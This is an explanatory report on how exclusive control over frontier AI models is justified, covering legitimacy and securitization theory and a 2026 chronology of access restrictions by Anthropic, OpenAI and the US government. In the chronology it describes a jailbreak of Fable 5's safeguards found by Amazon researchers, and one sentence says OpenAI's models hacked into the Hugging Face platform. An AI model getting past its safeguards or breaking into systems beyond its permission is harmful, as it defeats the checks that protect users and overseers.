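# How exclusive control over frontier AI is justified by safety, security and competitiveness

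## What exclusive control over AI is and how it gets justified

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and they and a few governments decide who may use them. Exclusive control is the power of one or a few such actors to use the strongest models and decide who else may. It comes in degrees, so a company that sells one model to the public still has some exclusive control if it keeps a stronger one back. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. Government became involved in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and then the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's strongest systems. The reasons they gave are of familiar types: preventing harm, protecting national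 security and keeping a national lead.

### What an actor can keep for itself

People who argue about "access" to AI often mean different things by it. The most basic form is having a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards without asking the developer, who can close a customer's account but can't recall copied weights. This is why open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly escape exclusive control, and why people who disagree about most other things worry about weights being stolen. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government might order companies to protect their weights purely to stop China from copying them, and that the same security measures would also keep the models from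 criminals.

Most users never handle a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where filters block some requests, and the developer can loosen those filters for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This group's exclusive access is largely permission to use the model with fewer safeguards.

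Exclusive control can also consist of getting access to a model before others do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for showing "covered frontier models", those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability, to the US government before release. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. The government gets access even before the trusted partners, the organisations approved to use a model before or beyond its general release. A month's lead may be worth far more with a model that finds software flaws than with a writing assistant, because an attacker can exploit a flaw only until somebody fixes it.

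A developer can also use a model only inside the company. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic staff spent weeks using Claude Mythos Preview internally and found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Internal use is the hardest form of exclusive control to discuss because no outside user can describe it.

The final right is to choose who else can use the model. Anthropic's model page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, records that Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners and that the company later restored access for a set of US organisations "following the US government's approval". Anthropic therefore shared this right with the government, which could refuse users the company had picked.

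Privileged access means earlier, fuller or less filtered use of a model than the public gets. RUSI distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who want to repair their own systems. An evaluator might need an unfiltered model for two weeks, while a hospital's security team might need a filtered one for years. So a justification for one form of control does not apply to the others. For example, a sound argument for guarding a model's weights may give a company no reason to keep the model for its own use.

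### Justifying power and having a right to it

Legitimation means justifying power to others. Legitimacy means that the power is rightful, judged by rules, reasons and consent. A company may be very good at justifying its power without that power being rightful, or may hold rightful power and justify it badly.

The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimate power as power that people believe to be legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) argues that this definition confuses legitimacy with belief in it, and he calls its influence "an almost unqualified disaster". If belief were enough, any government that persuaded people it was legitimate would be legitimate, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham instead holds that power is legitimate when one can justify it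 in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their believing it legitimate. On this view, a poll in which most people approved of an AI company's gatekeeping would measure how well the company had persuaded them. To judge the gatekeeping, one would have to look at the rules it follows, whether it does what its defenders say it does, and who agreed to it.

(The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Beetham reserves the word "legitimation" for public acts of consent by the governed. In the wider and more convenient sense, a press release can be legitimation too.)

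### Securitization

Some justifications are attempts to take a question out of ordinary politics. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise resist. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in *Security* (1998). On their account, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises, an issue may start outside politics. Public attention then makes it political, and governments decide about it under normal rules and in open debate. If someone presents it as a matter of survival, it can then be handled outside those rules.

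The appeal has five parts. A speaker with standing, such as a minister or a famous scientist, names something that has to survive. The theory calls this the "referent object", and it was traditionally the state. The speaker then describes a threat to its existence and uses that threat to justify an exceptional measure, such as secrecy or a ban without the usual hearings. Finally, an audience accepts or refuses the claim. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and the issue is handled as before.

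In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word is itself an act. An official who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary". Wæver acknowledges that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and sees no easy way to prevent this. Wæver prefers less security and more politics.

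In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a sentence that makes a good test of the scheme: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The speakers were well-known researchers and heads of AI companies. The thing to protect was humanity, the threat was extinction, and the audience was governments and the public. The exceptional measure is the element that fits least well, because the signers named none. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class the sentence as securitization, because dangers like nuclear war have historically called for exceptional governance. That inference seems a little hasty, since a government can give something priority through ordinary legislation.

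Their study is more persuasive when it distinguishes the language of threat from the language of risk in official texts. They coded 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The language of threat involves an adversary, an emergency and a call for extraordinary action, while the language of risk concerns causes of possible harm that institutions should monitor and manage more or less indefinitely. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages in that report and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the proportions were 1.60% and 20.32%. These figures don't establish a trend, because the researchers picked the texts by hand and a defence commission will discuss defence whatever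 its subject. They do show that officials can treat AI as a security matter without asking for emergency powers.

Speakers also differ in what they want to protect, even when they use the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and finds that all three speak of safety, risk and accountability but have no shared idea of what they are governing.

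Securitization theory fits governments better than it fits companies. A developer can withhold its own product under ordinary property and contract law, without exceptional measures. The theory applies when a state overrides those ordinary arrangements, or when a company wants the public to see a commercial decision as a protective one. The audience may also be hard to persuade. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of US officials who describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Their success depends on European firms, publics and policymakers, many of whom have had good experiences with the hardware.

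Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are explicit that successful securitization means only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded its audience, not that the threat is real. A government can win emergency powers against an imaginary danger, and a real danger can fail to find an audience. Critics of AI companies tend to use only the first possibility. Showing that a warning follows all five steps and benefits the speaker does not show that it is false. Showing that requires evidence about the models and what people do with them.

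### Four ways of justifying in language

Much justification is less overt than this. The linguist Theo van Leeuwen collected texts about a child's first day at school, including picture books, brochures for parents and teacher-training manuals, and looked in each for answers to the unspoken question "Why should we do this?" *Legitimation in discourse and communication* (Van Leeuwen, 2007) sorts the answers into four types, all easy to find in writing about AI.

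The plainest justification is authority, where people are expected to do something because someone entitled to require it has done so. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution". This phrase combines the authority of an office with the authority of law, and contains nothing about AI.

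Moral evaluation appeals to values that a writer usually leaves implicit. Project 2025, a policy agenda from over a hundred conservative organisations, calls on the United States to "Stop aiding the CCP's [Chinese Communist Party's] authoritarian approach to artificial intelligence". The argument depends on the adjective "authoritarian". A reader who opposes authoritarianism may not notice that the hard question of which kinds of trade or research count as aiding is left unanswered. Comparisons can also appeal to values implicitly, as when the extinction statement puts AI alongside nuclear war.

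Van Leeuwen uses "rationalization" to mean justifying an action by what it achieves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which announces early access for selected organisations, describes the aim as "giving their defenders a head start with our newest frontier model". Van Leeuwen holds that a purpose justifies an action only if a moral element accompanies it. Anthropic supplies one in the same sentence by saying that these organisations look after infrastructure on which billions of people depend.

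In stories, those who act rightly are rewarded and those who do not are punished. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company meets a challenge, learns from it, expects more of the same and looks ahead to the reward: "If we're successful, we hope to enable a permanent advantage for defenders." Other stories are cautionary, and the same one can support opposite conclusions. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI treats this as a reason to doubt the approach of restricting access to the strongest models, because the attackers used a commercially available model and added their own software around it. The same operation could as naturally be presented as a reason for restricting access.

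Sorting sentences this way helps a reader check them, though it doesn't determine whether they are true. A reader can look up whether the president has the authority. Whether defenders got a head start and used it is also a factual question. Evaluating a moral adjective requires an argument about the value behind it, and testing a story requires a second case that turned out differently.

### Three tests of legitimate power

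Beetham's tests apply to the power itself, whatever its holders say about it. For him, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules, and the subordinates have given evidence of consent.

A developer that declines to sell its own product will normally meet the test on rules. To meet it, a government has to point to a law that outsiders can read. RUSI contrasts the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to evaluate models are set out in published articles of the AI Act, with the classified threshold in the US order. Officials may be applying that threshold scrupulously, but outsiders cannot tell.

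To judge whether power is justified by shared reasons, Beetham asks whether it comes from a source that people regard as rightful, whether its holders have the qualities it calls for, and whether it serves a general interest beyond their own. AI developers do best on qualifications, since they know their models better than anyone else does, and worse on the source of their authority, because no public chose them. Most of the disagreement is about the general interest. Power can also lose legitimacy without anyone changing their mind. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, whose results drifted away from the share of votes cast while the public went on believing in representation. A restriction on a model could lose legitimacy in the same way. If it is justified only because no rival has anything comparable, that justification weakens when a rival catches up, even if everyone still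 holds the beliefs that once supported it.

For Beetham, consent means actions such as signing a contract, swearing an oath or voting. The motive hardly matters, so a company that joins Project Glasswing for commercial gain consents as much as one that joins out of public spirit. Beetham thinks each society settles by its own conventions whose consent should count. Partners can sign and American citizens can vote, but a hospital outside the programme, or a foreign government whose citizens have lost access, has no comparable way to agree or refuse. Consent is also worth less when given under evident pressure. The early-access framework in the US order is voluntary, but RUSI remarks that a government can command what companies now offer voluntarily.

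Beetham insists that legitimacy is a matter of degree. A restriction may be lawful and fairly well justified, yet have almost no consent from the people it shuts out.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

Framing means describing an issue so that one kind of threat and one kind of remedy stand out. The remedy usually implies who should control access. The people who built and tested a model seem best placed to decide who should have it if the danger lies in what the model can do, while the state seems best placed if the danger is a hostile power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 treats AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack, and either description gives the government a reason to intervene.

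Competitiveness, by contrast, is used to argue for less state control, at least at home. In the order's opening paragraph, President Trump attributes the US lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, the country's own companies should hold the technology and the state should mostly leave them alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how readily companies adopted this language when the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that open markets serve national security. The paper objects that this language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, objects similarly to "AI nationalism", which it says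 shuts down criticism. These objections concern how the language affects debate, not whether the rivalry with China is as serious as the companies say.

Speakers mix the framings freely, so the table shows tendencies. For example, the White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and global leadership as aims in a single sentence.

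| Framing | Threat named | Thing protected | Gatekeeper it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse of dangerous capabilities, or loss of control over AI | The public, or humanity as a whole | The developer |
| Security | Hostile states and AI-enabled attacks | The state, its networks and critical infrastructure | The state |
| Competitiveness | Loss of the lead to a rival country, or regulation that slows the leader down | National economic and technological leadership | National industry |

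## How access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government restricted access to frontier models in 2026. In April, one company chose which customers could use its product. By July, according to press reports, officials were approving the companies' lists of users. The government's only known use of a legal order was in June, when a directive led Anthropic to switch off two models.

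| Date and models | Who decided, and on what basis | Stated reason | Who had access | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, choosing its own customers | Hackers could exploit the model | 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 other organisations | Existing users got the successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June |
| 12 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by export-control directive | National security | No customers | Mythos 5 partly back on 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
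| 26 June: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI, at the government's request | The request, and uncertainty about cyber capabilities | About 20 partners | General release on 9 July |
| 30 November (announced): new Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic, by its own decision | Safety measures must keep pace with development | Not the general public | When Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use |

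### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the model's early-access programme. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but their names aren't on the project page.

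Anthropic sold participants access at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, and set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, both used the model and offered it on their cloud platforms.

No law or official required Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP wire story, reports that Anthropic's reason was the risk that hackers would exploit the model. The company set no date for wider access, which Axios reports would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

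The administration was also seeking wider access to Mythos when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Relations had only recently begun to recover from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software.

Less than two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* explains that the plan would have added about 70 organisations, bringing the total to about 120. This is why Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, give a figure of roughly 70 companies and organisations, while The Star gives 120. According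 to The Next Web, the objections concerned security and computing capacity. All this comes from anonymous accounts, and the official who spoke to Bloomberg described a disagreement that colleagues had raised with Anthropic in private, not an order. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that by early May officials were planning an executive order on vetting new models. The order would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design the vetting process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without having the power to block their release.

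President Trump was due to sign a draft AI executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony at the last moment, after inviting AI executives to attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump publicly explained that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to endanger the US lead over China.

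The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the May draft. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other partners got it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. The final text also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted in drafting the framework. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, though under a different power.

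Section 3 of the order, on access, first requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines the threshold for "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

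The section then calls for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government early access under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The two can also work together to select the trusted partners that get early access.

In the White House text, the 30 days come before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The word "other" makes the government the first trusted partner. A model released exactly as the order describes would therefore go to the government first, then to selected partners, and then to the public. The order limits only the length of the first stage. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond two purposes, "secure innovation"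 and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Clause 3(c) is the basis for calling the arrangement voluntary. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, and the clause rules that out. But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments, including export control. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that failed to get onto a partner list would need some other legal ground for a complaint.

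Other parts of the order support wider access. Section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section also sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

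Early reactions differed over whether the order was voluntary. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who called it voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction".

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing that only selected users would get Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone sends Fable 5 certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It does the same with some requests that look like distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Anthropic spent the weeks before the release testing these safeguards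 with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms.

Three days later the government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of the Glasswing launch partners, took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the company chose Bessent because large US banks' plans to use Mythos had already involved him in its rollout.

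The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

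A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic mentioned only "national security authorities" and did not name a statute. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and a weaker source, identifies the document as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, in this case before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider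 whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

The government's public reasons were general. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse powerful AI systems. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) appeared the same day. Anthropic complied but disputed both the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5's safeguards were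 unbreakable, and suspected that no developer could currently achieve that. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied across the industry.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought this action did not meet that standard. Amodei had already argued earlier in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block or reverse a release.

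### The approvals of 26 June

Two weeks after the directive, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for general use, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the main concern was who would use the model, since the government could approve a short list of American organisations but not the general public. DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet the organisations.

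On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The limited preview covered all three models, including Luna, whose selling points were speed and low cost.

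AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that there were roughly 20 customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them. Accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it notified the government. The AP describes the customers as "approved by the Trump administration", and Constantin writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) that officials approved each one individually.

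In its announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied with the request because it thought this was the best route to broad availability within weeks. Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's internal framework, and in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it had found bugs but had not produced a complete working attack unaided. But such tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools, and OpenAI gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The preview was therefore partly a concession to the government and partly a staged launch that OpenAI might have chosen anyway, though it is hard to tell from outside how much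 each counted.

The legal basis is no clearer. Constantin presents the restricted release as taking place under the June executive order, but the framework the order called for did not yet exist. Quartz (2026) judged that a government-curated list of users went beyond the voluntary review the order described. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or process behind it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, a Trump ally, warned that restricting access departed from Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race.

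The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July.

### The lifting of the export controls

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in service the next day. Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so access to it was restored only for approved partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. In that report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had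 a stake in these findings because Fable 5 is its product, but they are specific enough for others to check.

Anthropic still changed the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

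The company also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It agreed to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the controls were lifted after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and expand cooperation. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

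The episode showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these.

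After the controls were lifted, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5. By then, it planned to expand to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, well beyond the plans that the White House had opposed in April.

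### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun using a new programme, Gold Eagle, to decide which companies and other bodies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter and covered the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. According to Quartz (2026), Gold Eagle would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners got access to new models.

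The White House disputed this picture and called participation "voluntary", while CNBC's sources described approval as a requirement. The two accounts may be compatible, because a developer could be free to stay out of the programme but need approval for each partner once it had joined. It is hard to know, however, how free Anthropic felt to stay out five weeks after the June directive.

Constantin writes that until then the companies had made these decisions themselves. That was true of Glasswing in April, but in June the government had already approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5. If CNBC's sources are right, this approval became a standing procedure in July.

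It is unclear how Gold Eagle fits the executive order. Quartz calls it a clearinghouse programme, and the order required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July. But under the order, the clearinghouse's job is to find, check and repair software flaws, and a separate clause has the government and the developer choose partners together.

Google, meanwhile, announced on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

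### The unpublished framework

The order had given the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met in Washington to go over it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details.

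Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The timing of the secrecy was also awkward, because OpenAI had confirmed the month before that its models had hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face.

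Forlini could not tell whether the companies had seen a final text or a draft. Stan (2026) states in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration completed the framework on 1 August. By 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology had led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the political left and right asking the White House to publish it. According to Semafor reporting that Stan cites, the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions, so they could not know what the review would involve.

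Companies that wanted to use the models had a similar problem. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported that people outside the administration were confused about it.

At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The approach was much lighter than June's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

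### Anthropic's pause in November

The year's last major restriction, like its first, was a company's own choice. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause has no end date. It is to last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

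The same essay announced a second measure, which some coverage conflated with the first. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the alignment of the company's models and the security of their weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay postpones a stronger model but, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, takes nothing away from current customers.

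Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the training delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary steps as a first move towards rules that should bind every frontier developer.

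The pause applies only to general release. A new model could still go to selected partners, as Mythos Preview did in April, or stay in use inside the company.

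## The safety case: dangerous capabilities should start with few users

Most of the companies' restrictions in 2026 rest on one argument. It concerns what a model can do in anybody's hands, so it would apply even if there were no hostile states and no race with China. In its holders' own terms, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some abilities help attackers and defenders alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from someone repairing the code or from someone planning to break in.
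2. Nobody can take back a model's weights after releasing them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that people pass information on, so sharing it with a chosen few may end in sharing it with everyone.
3. Safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic wrote in April that it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models like Mythos.
4. Defenders need time, because they have to repair many flaws and an attacker needs only one.
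5. So access should begin with few users and widen as safeguards improve.

Developers can't recall weights once they are released, which is a reason to keep them private but doesn't justify keeping people off the developer's servers, where the developer can close an account at any time. However, closing an account doesn't disable a working attack that the user has already generated. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the case for starting with few users therefore depends mostly on safeguards being imperfect and defenders needing time.

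The safety case also depends on a forecast that others will soon have the same ability. If the ability were never going to spread, the developer could withhold the model from everyone, and if it had already spread, early access would give no one a head start. Anthropic made this forecast when it announced Mythos Preview, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

### GPT-2's staged release

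OpenAI acted on an early version of this argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and released a much smaller one. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many organisations reproduced it at first, and to give the field time for discussion.

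OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions with outside researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

The outside researchers did some testing in this time. A Cornell team found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further) to write propaganda. But OpenAI was losing its lead. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated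 GPT-2, and between August and November other organisations released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence about the danger either way, because the most capable version was not public while the company was looking for misuse. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which had staged the release of its own language model, applauded the intention in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one, and the experiment did succeed in that modest aim.

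### From staged release to structured access

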